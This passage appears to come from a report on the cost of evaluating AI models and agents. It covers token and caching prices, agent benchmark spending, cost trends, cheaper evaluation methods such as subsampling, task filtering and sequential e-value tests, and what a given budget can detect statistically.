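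A language model has no memory between requests. At each step, the scaffold therefore sends it the task, all its earlier commands and all their results, and the provider charges for that whole text as input. If the first prompt has b tokens, each step adds a tokens and the agent takes T steps, the total input is

$$Tb + a\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a long run nearly quadruples its input.

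Prompt caching reduces this cost. The provider stores the text it has already processed and charges less when the next request begins with the same text. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of cached tokens at about a tenth of the normal input price. The table shows the effect for an agent that starts with 2,000 tokens and adds 1,000 per step, 300 of them its own output. Prices per million tokens are $3 for input, $0.30 for cached input and $15 for output.

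| Steps | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65,000 | $0.24 | $0.09 |
| 50 | 1,325,000 | $4.20 | $0.76 |
| 100 | 5,150,000 | $15.90 | $2.27 |

The example leaves out the fee some providers charge for storing text in the cache. A scaffold that rewrites or shortens the earlier conversation loses the discount on everything after the change.

Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, measured token use and cost over 2,700 runs of Kimi K3 on five tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The provider had cached 96.3% of the input. Output was 2.7% of all tokens but 51.1% of the cost. New input accounted for 13.4% of the cost and cached input for the remaining 35.5%. These shares imply that a cached token cost about a tenth as much as a new input token, which agrees with Gundlach and colleagues. Without caching, the same runs would have cost about four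 times as much.

Smékal concludes that shortening the input affects only a small part of the cost and that reducing the number of steps matters more. His advice about steps is sound, since each one adds output and lengthens the input of every later step. But input accounted for almost half of the cost, so a shorter context could save a useful amount as long as the scaffold keeps the cache intact.

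Providers offer discounts to customers who submit requests in batches and can wait for the answers. Batching suits ordinary benchmarks, where every question is independent, and a 50% discount would halve the token bill without changing the statistics. Batching works poorly for agents because an agent needs the result of each step before it can take the next. A 50-step run would have to wait for 50 batches in a row.

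### What agent evaluations have cost

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed public accounts of evaluation costs in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks in 21,730 agent runs for about $40,000, or $1.84 per run. The average cost of running a whole benchmark once ranged from $13 for ScienceAgentBench, which tests data analysis, to more than $450 for Online Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites. They did not test Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected that to cost about $20,000.

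By April 2026 the leaderboard had more results. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives the cheapest and most expensive full runs on each benchmark, including these six.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Cheapest | Most expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 data-analysis tasks | $0.19 | $77 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Airline customer service | $0.31 | $180 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces results of 45 papers | $2 | $510 |
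| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Repairs 50 software bugs | $4 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 tasks on websites | $5 | $1,610 |
| GAIA | Questions that need web search and reasoning | $7.80 | $2,829 |

On each of these benchmarks, the most expensive run cost at least 200 times as much as the cheapest. Token prices account for part of this range. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, compared with $0.10 and $0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most of the models tested are from 2025, so the upper figures show how expensive a full run can be, not what it would cost with a current model.

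Smékal's runs suggest that newer coding agents can be much cheaper. The geometric mean cost per run was $0.117 at low effort and $0.561 at the maximum setting, so 500 tasks would cost roughly $60 to $280 at those rates. The full SWE-bench Verified would probably cost more, because Kimi K3 solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time, and harder tasks usually take more steps. A geometric mean also gives less weight to very expensive runs than the arithmetic mean, which determines the total cost.

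### The scaffold's share of the bill

Spending more does not reliably produce a higher score. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold solved 40% of the tasks for $1,577, while GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold solved 42% for $171, about a ninth of the cost. The two-point difference doesn't show which agent was better, because by Wang's rule of thumb the difference between two scores on 300 tasks has a standard error of about 2.8 points.

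The models in this pair differed as well as the scaffolds, although people often cite the pair as evidence of the scaffold's effect. Claude models did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so the effects of model and scaffold depend on each other. The comparisons in which Kapoor and colleagues kept the model the same are better evidence. A general-purpose scaffold was cheaper than one designed for the benchmark in 20 of 24 cases, but it was usually less accurate. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the specialized scaffold was more accurate in 11 of 12 comparisons.

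The scaffold can greatly affect cost because it determines how much of each web page or file the model reads, how often the model checks its work and when it gives up. In another study, by Exgentic, the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between agent configurations, according to the Hugging Face article.

More reasoning does not reliably improve accuracy either, and it is more certain to raise the cost. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher effort for 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and accuracy stayed the same or fell in 21 of them. In their abstract, they describe this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which overstates the result because the 21 include ties. With small benchmarks and few repeats, such a split is also compatible with a modest average gain.

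Some of the money is wasted on faulty setups. Kapoor and colleagues spent a significant sum on one customer-service scaffold before they discovered that its built-in examples came from the benchmark, and they had to discard the results. Doing a few trial runs and reading the transcripts carefully can expose such faults before a full run.

### Grading, machines and failed savings

Grading costs almost nothing for most benchmarks with an answer key, but it becomes a major expense when a language model has to judge long pieces of work. In PaperBench, an agent tries to replicate 20 machine learning papers, and a judge checks the results against 8,316 criteria. The Hugging Face article breaks down the cost for an agent based on o1.

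| Item | Cost per paper | Cost for 20 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens for the agent | $400 | $8,000 |
| Grading by o3-mini | $66 | $1,320 |
| 12 hours on an A10 GPU at $1.50 an hour | $18 | $360 |
| Total | $484 | $9,680 |

The article rounds its total to $9,500. If o1 also did the grading, grading would cost about $830 per paper, twice as much as the agent's work. A reduced version, PaperBench Code-Dev, costs about $4,200. It checks the code without running it, so it doesn't test whether the replication works.

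GPU time accounts for about half the cost of running MLE-bench with o1-preview. An agent spends 24 hours on each of 75 competitions, which takes 1,800 GPU-hours, or $2,700 at $1.50 an hour. Tokens bring the total to about $5,500. A cheaper language model would reduce only the token cost, since each attempt gets a fixed amount of GPU time. Repeating any of these evaluations multiplies its whole running cost.

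### Estimating the bill in advance

A small trial gives a much better estimate of cost than the price list. Smékal predicted the cost of a coding task under 33 combinations of task description and reasoning effort. He used four tasks to calculate the ratio of each combination's cost to the average, then applied those ratios to a fifth task. Without any run on the new task, the predictions were typically off by 161%. One run at low effort, which cost 11 cents, reduced the error to 36%, and ten runs reduced it only to 25%.

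To be 90% sure of covering the cost of a given combination, he would have had to multiply the one-run prediction by 1.9. This margin is sensible for a single task, but it is based on five tasks and one model. Costs average out over a benchmark, so a trial for a whole evaluation should run many tasks once each instead of a few tasks repeatedly.

The wording of a task also affects the cost of an evaluation. When Smékal replaced a full specification with a short description of the problem, the average cost rose by 29.7%, and on one task it rose by 115%. The share of tasks solved did not clearly change. Two groups that test the same agent with different prompts can therefore report similar scores but different costs.

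Identical runs also vary, typically differing from their average by a factor of about 1.34 in Smékal's data. Chen and colleagues found that the amount of reasoning on the same question could vary by a factor of up to 9.7. An evaluator can limit extreme cases by capping the tokens or money spent on each answer, but a low cap will cause some answers to fail that would otherwise have been correct. Moon allowed 64,000 output tokens per mathematics problem.

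### Falling prices and rising bills

Evaluation is becoming both cheaper and more expensive, depending on what stays fixed. Gundlach and colleagues combined past token prices with records of how many tokens models used on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They estimated the price trend with the regression

$$\log(\text{benchmark cost}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\mathrm{logit}(\text{score}) + \beta_2\,t$$

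where logit(score) is the logarithm of the score divided by one minus the score, and t is time in years. The coefficient β₂ describes how fast the cost changes when the score stays the same. They restricted the main analysis to models that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost at a fixed score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
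| Practice problems in the style of AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize the fall in the price of reaching a given score as a factor of five to ten each year. The evidence is good for science and mathematics questions, but the coding estimate comes from only 13 data points, and its interval includes no fall. Most of the decline came from more efficient models, which they estimate cut the price by a factor of about three each year. Cheaper hardware and competition contributed the rest.

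Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain how this cost can rise while the price of inference falls. If the price falls tenfold but a slightly higher score requires 100 times as much inference, the record-holder becomes ten times as expensive to run. The exact rate of increase is uncertain because it is estimated from only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark.

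Suppose testing today's best model costs $1,000. If these trends continue, testing a model with the same score a year later would cost $100 to $200, while testing the new best model would cost $3,000 to $18,000. Comparing leading models therefore keeps getting more expensive, even though testing models at any fixed level of ability gets cheaper.

A post from the AI safety group Redwood Research attributes the rising cost per task to longer tasks. It estimates that leading models complete tasks at the limit of their ability for about 3% of what a human would cost, and that this share has not grown. That matters for whether AI labour is affordable, but an evaluator still has to pay for the longer tasks, whatever a human would charge.

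Estimates of how fast costs are falling differ because they measure different things. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) gives a range from a factor of 9 to a factor of 900 a year, depending on the benchmark score. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures partly to counting the cost of the whole benchmark, including the extra tokens that reasoning models use. They also started in 2024, after what may have been an unusually rapid early decline. Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate, which allows for the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget, is a factor of 13 a year.

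Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline using list prices for all the models on sale, not just the cheapest at each level, and adjusting for ability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at a fixed ability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval roughly 10% to 59%). Half of the total decline came in two months, when new models entered the market, and there was no clear fall in the first seven months of 2026.

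The price of a completed task matters more to evaluators than the price of a token, but Zhu could not establish whether the price per task had fallen. All twelve of his intervals for the change in that price include zero, and he withdrew a result from an earlier version of the paper. His token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and he had to apply them to every earlier month. They also covered only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate, so his result doesn't contradict that estimate.

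Waiting for a particular model to become cheaper usually saves little, so researchers who rerun an old baseline next year can generally expect to pay about the same as today. Zhu found that the prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year, because most of the improvement in price comes from new models. Some models are exceptions, such as o3, whose price fell by 80% after its release.

Waiting for a newer model with the same ability saves much more, but the result may arrive too late to be useful. Cottier estimates that thorough, timely testing of leading models could cost millions of dollars a year. He argues that it is still worth doing, because an ability that is expensive to test today will soon be cheap enough for many people to use.

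## Ways to spend less and what they lose

Caching and batch discounts lower the price of each answer. An evaluator can also collect fewer answers by asking fewer questions, stopping early or using results that others have already paid for. The savings can be large, but a method that still correctly ranks models that differ widely in performance may fail to distinguish two that perform similarly.

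### Shortened benchmarks

The largest savings come from benchmarks of single questions. Perlitz and colleagues studied Stanford's HELM suite and found that 100 to 200 times less compute gave nearly the same ranking, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. In their procedure, Flash-HELM, the evaluator gives every model a few questions, then gives more only to the models near the top.

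Suppose an evaluator compares 32 models on 10,000 questions. A full evaluation takes 320,000 answers. Giving 100 questions to every model, 1,000 to the best eight and all 10,000 to the best two takes 31,200. The comparison between the last two models is as precise as in the full evaluation, but the other 30 have only rough scores. A good model can also be eliminated by chance. On 100 questions at 50% accuracy, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 5 points, so a model that is 5 points better than a rival scores below it about 16% of the time. The early rounds should therefore keep more candidates than the evaluator needs in the end.

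Another approach is to choose the questions carefully. tinyBenchmarks, by Polo and colleagues, reduces MMLU from about 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. It uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. In a common version, a model with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where b is the question's difficulty and a its discrimination, which measures how sharply the probability of success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time.

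The method first estimates these values from earlier models' answers. It then groups questions with similar values and chooses one from each group. A new model answers only the chosen questions, and each answer counts in proportion to the size of its question's group. This assumes that the same questions are hard for the new model as for the earlier ones.

If the 2% is an average absolute error, it corresponds to a standard error of about 2.5 points. A random set of 100 questions would have a standard error of 5 points at 50% accuracy, so the chosen questions would give about the same precision as 400 random ones.

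More recent tests found no such advantage. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, compared several ways of shortening 70 text, multimodal and agent benchmarks. The table gives the average absolute error of the estimated score, in points, for text and agent benchmarks. BestRand is the paper's own method.

| Questions kept | Text: random | Text: tinyBenchmarks | Text: BestRand | Agents: random | Agents: tinyBenchmarks | Agents: BestRand |
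|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.37 | 7.45 | 6.27 | 13.32 | 13.10 | 11.94 |
| 10% | 3.17 | 3.26 | 2.67 | 5.48 | 5.96 | 4.82 |
| 20% | 2.11 | 2.26 | 1.73 | 3.65 | 3.80 | 3.14 |
| 50% | 1.05 | 1.45 | 0.85 | 1.82 | 2.27 | 1.56 |

On average, tinyBenchmarks was slightly worse than choosing questions at random. It was also worse when Ling and colleagues chose the questions using older models and tested newer ones, with an average error of 2.27 points compared with 2.01 for random choice. These tests put tinyBenchmarks at a disadvantage because they used only five earlier models to choose the questions. Methods that learn from past answers improved with more models, and with hundreds or thousands of models the best were about as good as BestRand.

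Most random subsets give small errors, but a few give large ones, usually because they happen to be too easy or too hard for every model. BestRand is meant to avoid those few. The evaluator draws a pool four times the size of the final subset, runs five cheap probe models on it, and draws 128 candidate subsets from the pool. The evaluator then keeps the candidate on which the probes' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. If nobody has run the probes before, they add to the cost. To keep 20% of a benchmark, five probes must each answer 80% of it, which equals four full evaluations. Each new model then saves 0.8 of an evaluation, so the method breaks even after five models if the probes cost as much per answer as the models under test.

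BestRand helps a comparison less than it helps a single score, because pairing already cancels the error that both models share. Suppose the errors of two models' scores on 100 questions each have a standard deviation of 5 points and a correlation of 0.5. Removing all the shared error would reduce the error of each score to 3.5 points, but the error of the difference would stay at 5 points.

Two models with accuracy near 50% must differ by 2.80 × √(0.25/100) = 14 points for a plain comparison on 100 questions to detect the difference with 80% power. A comparison on all 14,042 MMLU questions would detect a difference of 1.2 points. Even if tinyBenchmarks achieves its 2% error, a comparison on its 100 chosen questions would detect no difference smaller than about 7 to 10 points, depending on how much the errors in the two models' estimated scores cancel. This is precise enough to rank models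 that are tens of points apart, as they were on many older leaderboards.

### Why good questions are not enough

Wang argues that when prediction noise is high, no small set of questions can give a reliable signal, however well they are chosen. Item response theory shows why. If two models' abilities differ by a small amount Δ, their chances of success on a question differ by about ap(1 − p)Δ. With one answer from each model, the variance of the difference is about 2p(1 − p). The information a question gives about the gap is the squared difference in chances divided by this variance, which is proportional to a²p(1 − p) and greatest at p = 0.5.

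If a = 1 and Δ = 0.2, the gap is 5 points on questions that both models get right about half the time, and detecting it takes 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 1,570 questions. On questions they get right about 90% of the time, the gap is only 1.8 points, and detecting it takes about 4,360. Choosing the first kind of question therefore cuts the number needed by almost two thirds, but 1,570 is still far more than 100.

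Questions with higher discrimination help more. Doubling the discrimination parameter *a* would reduce the number to about 390. But a slightly better model nearly always solves a highly discriminating question, while a slightly worse one nearly always fails it. A question that both models get right on some attempts and wrong on others can't be highly discriminating. Wang also cites two earlier studies that found item response theory works poorly for language models.

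Averaging 16 answers to each of 100 chosen questions would reduce the prediction noise but not the data noise, and it requires as many answers as asking 1,600 questions once. Wang's objection is weaker for multiple-choice tests where the software reads the probability of the correct option, since these have no prediction noise.

### Dropping the easiest and hardest tasks

Agent benchmarks already have fewer tasks, and each task requires a long run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes running new agents only on tasks solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts.

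A task that both agents always pass, or both always fail, adds no evidence of a difference between them. Suppose agents A and B attempt 100 tasks. Both pass 50, both fail 30, A alone passes 15, and B alone passes five. McNemar's exact test uses only the 20 tasks on which they disagree and gives a p-value of 0.041. If the evaluator had known to leave out 60 of the 80 tasks on which the agents agreed, the p-value would have been the same at 40% of the cost.

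The gap would grow, however, from 10 points on 100 tasks to 25 points on 40. The shorter test covers tasks that were moderately difficult for earlier agents, so its scores aren't comparable with scores on the full benchmark. The evaluator also can't know in advance which tasks the two agents will agree on. The filter relies on other agents' results, and a new agent may fail a task that the others found easy or solve one that they all failed.

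Ndzomga tested the filter on eight agent benchmarks, using published results from up to 101 agents per benchmark. For seven of the benchmarks, the table shows how closely the ranking on the shorter test matched the full ranking (1 is a perfect match), with random subsets of the same size for comparison. The saving is for a typical agent.

| Benchmark | Tasks kept | Match, filtered | Match, average random subset | Match, worst random subset | Saving per full run |
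|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39 of 89 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | Not available |
| GAIA | 82 of 165 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 | $70 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 21 of 50 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.70 | $95 |
| USACO | 93 of 307 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.70 | $39 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 28 of 50 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.71 | $10 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 15 of 45 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.59 | $44 |
| Online Mind2Web | 95 of 300 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.54 | $189 |

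The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, making a full run about 1.8 to 3.3 times cheaper. The Hugging Face article rounds this to 2 to 3.5 times. On Terminal-Bench, a random subset did just as well on average. On the other benchmarks, the filter helped mainly by avoiding the worst random subsets. Most of the benefit came from leaving out the hardest tasks, and keeping the easiest tasks worked nearly as well as keeping those of middle difficulty.

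These figures probably overstate how well all the short tests match the full benchmark's ranking. The tasks kept are also part of the full benchmark, so a lucky success on one of them raises an agent's position in both rankings. The effect of this shared luck is considerable because each agent attempted every task only once on most of these benchmarks.

A ranking that closely matches the full benchmark's still puts many pairs of agents in the wrong order. When Ndzomga tested agents whose scaffold had played no part in choosing the tasks, even the best selection method for each benchmark typically put about 10% of pairs in the wrong order. That would be about 43 of the 435 pairs among 30 agents. Most of these pairs probably have similar scores, and those are the pairs an evaluator most needs help with. With a single attempt at each of the 21 remaining SWE-bench tasks, an evaluator could reliably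 detect only differences of about 31 points or more on those tasks.

The filter fails when few tasks have middling success rates. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it left only four of 65 tasks. It also needs initial full results from five to ten agents, and about 15 for a stable choice of tasks. Even with ten agents, the observed success rate of a task with a true rate of 80% would fall in the 30% to 70% band about a third of the time.

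As agents improve, the chosen tasks become too easy. If two new agents solve 95% and 97% of them, the difference between the agents may lie in the hard tasks that the filter removed. Ndzomga therefore recommends another full run after a large jump in ability and advises against using the short test for claims about absolute performance.

No general method exists for compressing benchmarks that require training a model. Testing one new model design on The Well, a collection of 16 datasets of physics simulations, takes 80 training runs of 12 hours each, which is 960 GPU-hours or about $2,400. Leaving out some of the datasets would save money, but the benchmark would then cover fewer kinds of physics.

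### Stopping when the result is clear

An evaluator could also stop early if one model is far ahead, for example after 200 of 1,000 planned questions. But the ordinary significance test assumes that the number of questions was fixed in advance. Suppose that two models are equally good, and the evaluator tests the difference after every 100 questions and stops as soon as it is significant at the 5% level. With up to ten tests, the probability of a false positive is about 19%, because each test is another chance for a random difference to cross the threshold. With no limit on the number of tests, a false positive would eventually be certain.

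Anytime-valid tests let the evaluator check the results after every question. They use e-values, which *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) defines as non-negative random quantities with an expected value of at most 1 when there is no real effect. One example is the fortune of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on fair coin tosses without borrowing. No strategy can raise its expected value above $1, and the probability that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. Likewise, an evaluator whose e-value starts at 1, and who stops and reports a difference when it reaches 20, has a false-positive rate of at most 5%, however often they check.

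To compare models A and B, the evaluator can bet on the questions that only one of them gets right. If the models are equally good, each has a 50% chance of winning any such question. To detect a model A that wins 60% of them, the evaluator multiplies the running total by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 whenever A wins and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 whenever B wins. The bet is fair because the expected multiplier is 1 when the models are equally good. The table shows the total when A wins exactly 60%.

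| Disagreements | A wins | B wins | Ordinary z | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.63 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 1.41 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 2.00 | 7.5 |
| 150 | 90 | 60 | 2.45 | 20.5 |

An ordinary test planned for 100 disagreements would find this result significant. The betting test continues to about 150, which is the price of being allowed to stop at any time. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (2026) gives the average stopping point as roughly the logarithm of the threshold divided by the average growth of the logarithm per observation. Here that is

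$$\frac{\ln 20}{0.6 \ln 1.2 + 0.4 \ln 0.8} = \frac{3.00}{0.0201} \approx 149$$

If the models disagree on a quarter of all questions, 149 disagreements take about 600 questions, and A's true lead is 5 points.

On a benchmark with 1,000 questions, this test would detect the 5-point lead about 84% of the time and use about 540 questions on average. A fixed test for the same one-sided claim would need about 690 for equal power. If A really wins 70% of the disagreements, a 10-point lead, the betting test stops after about 200 questions. If the models are equally good, it usually runs through all 1,000. Sequential testing thus saves most when the gap is larger than the evaluator planned for and can cost more when there is no gap. (To allow for a win by either model, the evaluator makes a second set of bets on B and raises both thresholds to 40.)

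*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that multiplying likelihood ratios in this way is equivalent to Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test without its rule for stopping early in favour of no difference.

A comparison that stops early exaggerates the gap between the models. For the total to reach 20 at the 50th disagreement, A must have won at least 35 of the 50, or 70%, even if its true share is 60%. The test is still valid as evidence that A is better, but the observed gap is a poor estimate of how much better.

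In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) apply the idea to estimating one model's accuracy. They run a separate bet against every possible accuracy and discard an accuracy when its bet reaches the threshold. The accuracies that remain form a confidence sequence, a range that stays valid however often the evaluator checks it. They also use earlier models' results to choose the next question, but choosing uniformly at random gave narrower ranges on some of their synthetic datasets. The paper is a preliminary version, and its method doesn't directly compare two models.

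Sequential tests need questions in random order, but shuffling does not make related questions independent. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a test of whether vision-language models understand price charts, uses a sequential test based on betting because evaluators often stop paid API runs early. Its pairs of charts are grouped into episodes, and the pairs within an episode are related, so its valid test places one bet per episode instead of one per pair.

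### Borrowing information from cheap measurements

A cheap measurement on many questions can improve an expensive one on a few. Suppose experts grade 100 of a model's answers and find 62% correct, while an automatic grader marks all 10,000. The grader accepts 70% of those 100 but only 66% of the full set. By its marks, the 100 answers are 4 points better than the full set, so the evaluator lowers the experts' figure by the same amount, to 58%. The grader is 8 points too lenient on this sample, but constant leniency cancels out because it raises both of the grader's averages equally.

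Let y be the expensive mark and f the cheap one, with n questions that have both and N that have the cheap one. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar{y}_n + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_N - \bar{f}_n)$$

With λ = 1, as in the example, this is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, where f is usually the output of a machine learning model. Statisticians have long used the same formula with an adjustable λ and call f a control variate. If N is much larger than n, the variance is

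$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(y) + \lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(f) - 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(y, f)}{n}$$

With λ = 1, the adjustment helps only if the covariance of y and f is more than half the variance of f. When the two marks have equal variance, their correlation r must exceed 0.5, and a grader with a lower correlation makes the estimate worse. The best value of λ is Cov(y, f)/Var(f), which reduces the variance to 1 − r² times the original. With this λ, 100 expert marks give the same precision as 278 expert marks without the adjustment if r is 0.8, but only 133 if r is 0.5 and 110 if r is 0.3.

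Past results can serve as the cheap measurement. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, predict the chance that a new model will answer each question correctly, using the records of earlier models. They then ask the new model a limited number of questions and correct the average prediction:

$$\phi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat{p}_j + \frac{z_i - \hat{p}_i}{N q_i}$$

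Here p̂ is the predicted chance of success, z is the model's actual mark on the chosen question i, and q is the probability of choosing that question. The final estimate is the average of φ over the questions asked. The method chooses questions with uncertain outcomes more often, and dividing by q corrects for this. Poor predictions widen the confidence interval but don't bias the estimate, whereas the tinyBenchmarks estimate depends on its predictions being right.

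Wu and colleagues used the past results of about 2,200 older models to evaluate 2,200 newer ones. When the past results were complete, 1,500 questions from MMLU-Pro gave as narrow an interval as about 7,500 randomly chosen ones, and the intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time. With only 0.1% of the past results, the advantage was small. On a benchmark with no past results, information from another benchmark increased the effective number of questions by at most 32%. With no relevant information, the method has no advantage over random sampling.

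The saving is fivefold for one model's score but only roughly twofold for a comparison of two models, because pairing already removes much of the variation in difficulty that the predictions explain. At 50% accuracy, with each model answering 1,500 questions, the minimum detectable effect is about 2.3 points with this method and about 3.4 points with a simple paired comparison on random questions from the same set.

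Prediction noise, the randomness in a model's answer to a given question, also limits the gain, because past records cannot predict it. If success probabilities follow the distribution Wang found, knowing them perfectly would multiply the effective number of questions by only about 2.5 for a model with 50% accuracy. The fivefold gain therefore suggests that these results contained less of this noise than Wang's distribution implies. The gain would probably be smaller for reasoning models that sample long answers. The intervals also cover only the score on this fixed set of questions.

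### Reusing published results

The simplest way to save money is to run only one of the two models. If someone has published the other model's result on every question, the evaluator can make a full paired comparison at half the cost. The public repository of SWE-bench submissions makes this possible for many coding agents. Qiu collected the repository's results for SWE-bench Verified in November 2026 and found 135 submissions with a file listing the tasks they solved.

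The files record only one attempt per task, so readers can't use them to separate data noise from prediction noise. Wang therefore asks benchmark maintainers to release several answers per question where possible. Ndzomga recommends a single table with a row for each agent and task that also gives the result, scaffold, model and date. A separate row for each attempt would also let others estimate prediction noise.

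Results are often hard to reuse because their formats differ. Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition, provides a common format, software that converts the logs of popular evaluation programs into it, and a shared repository of contributed results. The Hugging Face article claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than all compression techniques combined. That looks exaggerated, since the difficulty filter alone roughly halves the cost of an agent benchmark, but reuse keeps every task.

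Comparing new results with published ones can mislead if the tests differed. Devstral-2's scores on SWE-bench Verified differed by almost 30 points between two scaffolds, so someone who ran it in one scaffold and compared the result with a published score from the other could find a gap that large even though the model was the same. The standard error, about 2 points, would not reflect the change of scaffold because it covers only random variation. A different memory limit, a revised set of tasks, or a new model version under an old name can cause the same kind of error.

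Ndzomga found that old data is less useful for predicting the scores of agents with a new scaffold. The short tests explained about 90% of the variation in full scores for agents similar to those already tested, but only 65% for agents with a new scaffold. On Online Mind2Web, predictions for agents with a new scaffold were worse than guessing the average score. Predicted rankings lost much less accuracy than predicted scores did.

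Published scores can also be too high. If a team runs its agent three times and submits the best score, and the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, the submitted score will on average be about 1.3 points above the agent's expected score.

An evaluator can check an old result by rerunning the old system on some of the tasks, but a small check detects only large shifts in the score. Fifty tasks with one attempt each would reliably reveal a shift of about 20 points, and 200 tasks would reveal a shift of about 10. To compare models that differ by a few points, the evaluator needs records of the exact model version, scaffold, task set and resource limits, or has to run both models again.

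## What a given budget can detect

The sample-size formula and the price of an answer together determine what a budget can detect. Suppose an evaluator divides a budget B equally between two models, and an answer from either model costs c. Each model can then answer n = B/(2c) questions once. At 50% accuracy, by Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons, the minimum detectable effect is

$$\delta = 2.80\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}} = \frac{1.40}{\sqrt{n}} = 1.98\sqrt{\frac{c}{B}}$$

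At $1.84 per run, a $1,000 budget lets each of two agents attempt about 270 tasks, which is enough to detect a difference of 8.5 points. Detecting a difference half that size takes four times the budget.

The table gives the detectable effect in points for three budgets.

| One answer or attempt | Price | $1,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths answer, Claude Sonnet 5 | $0.07 | 1.7 | 0.5* | 0.2* |
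| Maths answer, Claude Fable 5 | $0.22 | 2.9 | 0.9* | 0.3* |
| Coding agent run, Kimi K3 | $0.56 | 4.7* | 1.5* | 0.5* |
| Agent run, average over nine benchmarks | $1.84 | 8.5 | 2.7* | 0.8* |
| PaperBench paper, o1 agent | $475 | Out of reach | 43 | 14* |

An asterisk means the budget pays for more attempts per model than the benchmark has tasks. MMLU-Pro, used for the first two rows, has about 12,000 questions, SWE-bench Verified, used for the agents, has 500 tasks, and PaperBench has 20 papers.

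The maths prices are Moon's averages on AIME 2026. The Kimi K3 price is Smékal's figure for maximum effort, which is probably too low for a whole benchmark. The $1.84 comes from Kapoor and colleagues' Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) and reflects models from 2025. The PaperBench price is even older. If a current model costs a quarter as much per attempt, the detectable effect halves for the same budget.

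At 90% accuracy, all the detectable effects in the table would be 40% smaller. But two models that both score about 90% can't differ by much, so the evaluator may also need to detect a smaller difference.

### When the tasks run out

The figures with asterisks assume tasks that nobody has written yet. On an existing benchmark, any money left after running every task once can only pay for repeats, which reduce prediction noise but not data noise. The next table shows what repeats achieve on four benchmarks. It assumes that the data noise in the difference between two models is half as large as the prediction noise, which is roughly the upper end of what Wang typically found on MATH500. The effects are in points and apply to claims about similar tasks in general. Costs are for both models together, at $0.07 per answer for AIME and GPQA-Diamond and $0.56 per run for SWE-bench Verified.

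| Benchmark | Tasks | Cost of one pass | Effect, one pass | Effect, ten passes | Effect, unlimited passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 30 | $4 | 26 | 14 | 11 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | $28 | 10 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | $560 | 6.6 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| PaperBench | 20 | $19,000 | 31 | 17 | 14 |

On GPQA-Diamond, ten passes cost about $280 and bring the smallest detectable difference within a point of the limit set by the existing questions. A group with $10,000 would gain almost nothing by spending the rest on more passes, but it could pay experts to write more questions. At the price Bowyer and colleagues give for the contract-reading test CUAD, about $3,900 per document, 100 new items would cost $390,000.

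Both cost and the number of tasks limit what PaperBench can detect, but its row overstates the smallest detectable difference because the calculation treats each replication as a pass or a fail. The judge gives partial credit for the criteria an agent meets, and fractional scores usually vary less. If the gap between two agents had a standard deviation of 20 points from paper to paper, running each agent once on all 20 papers could detect a difference of about 13 points instead of 31, for the same $19,000.

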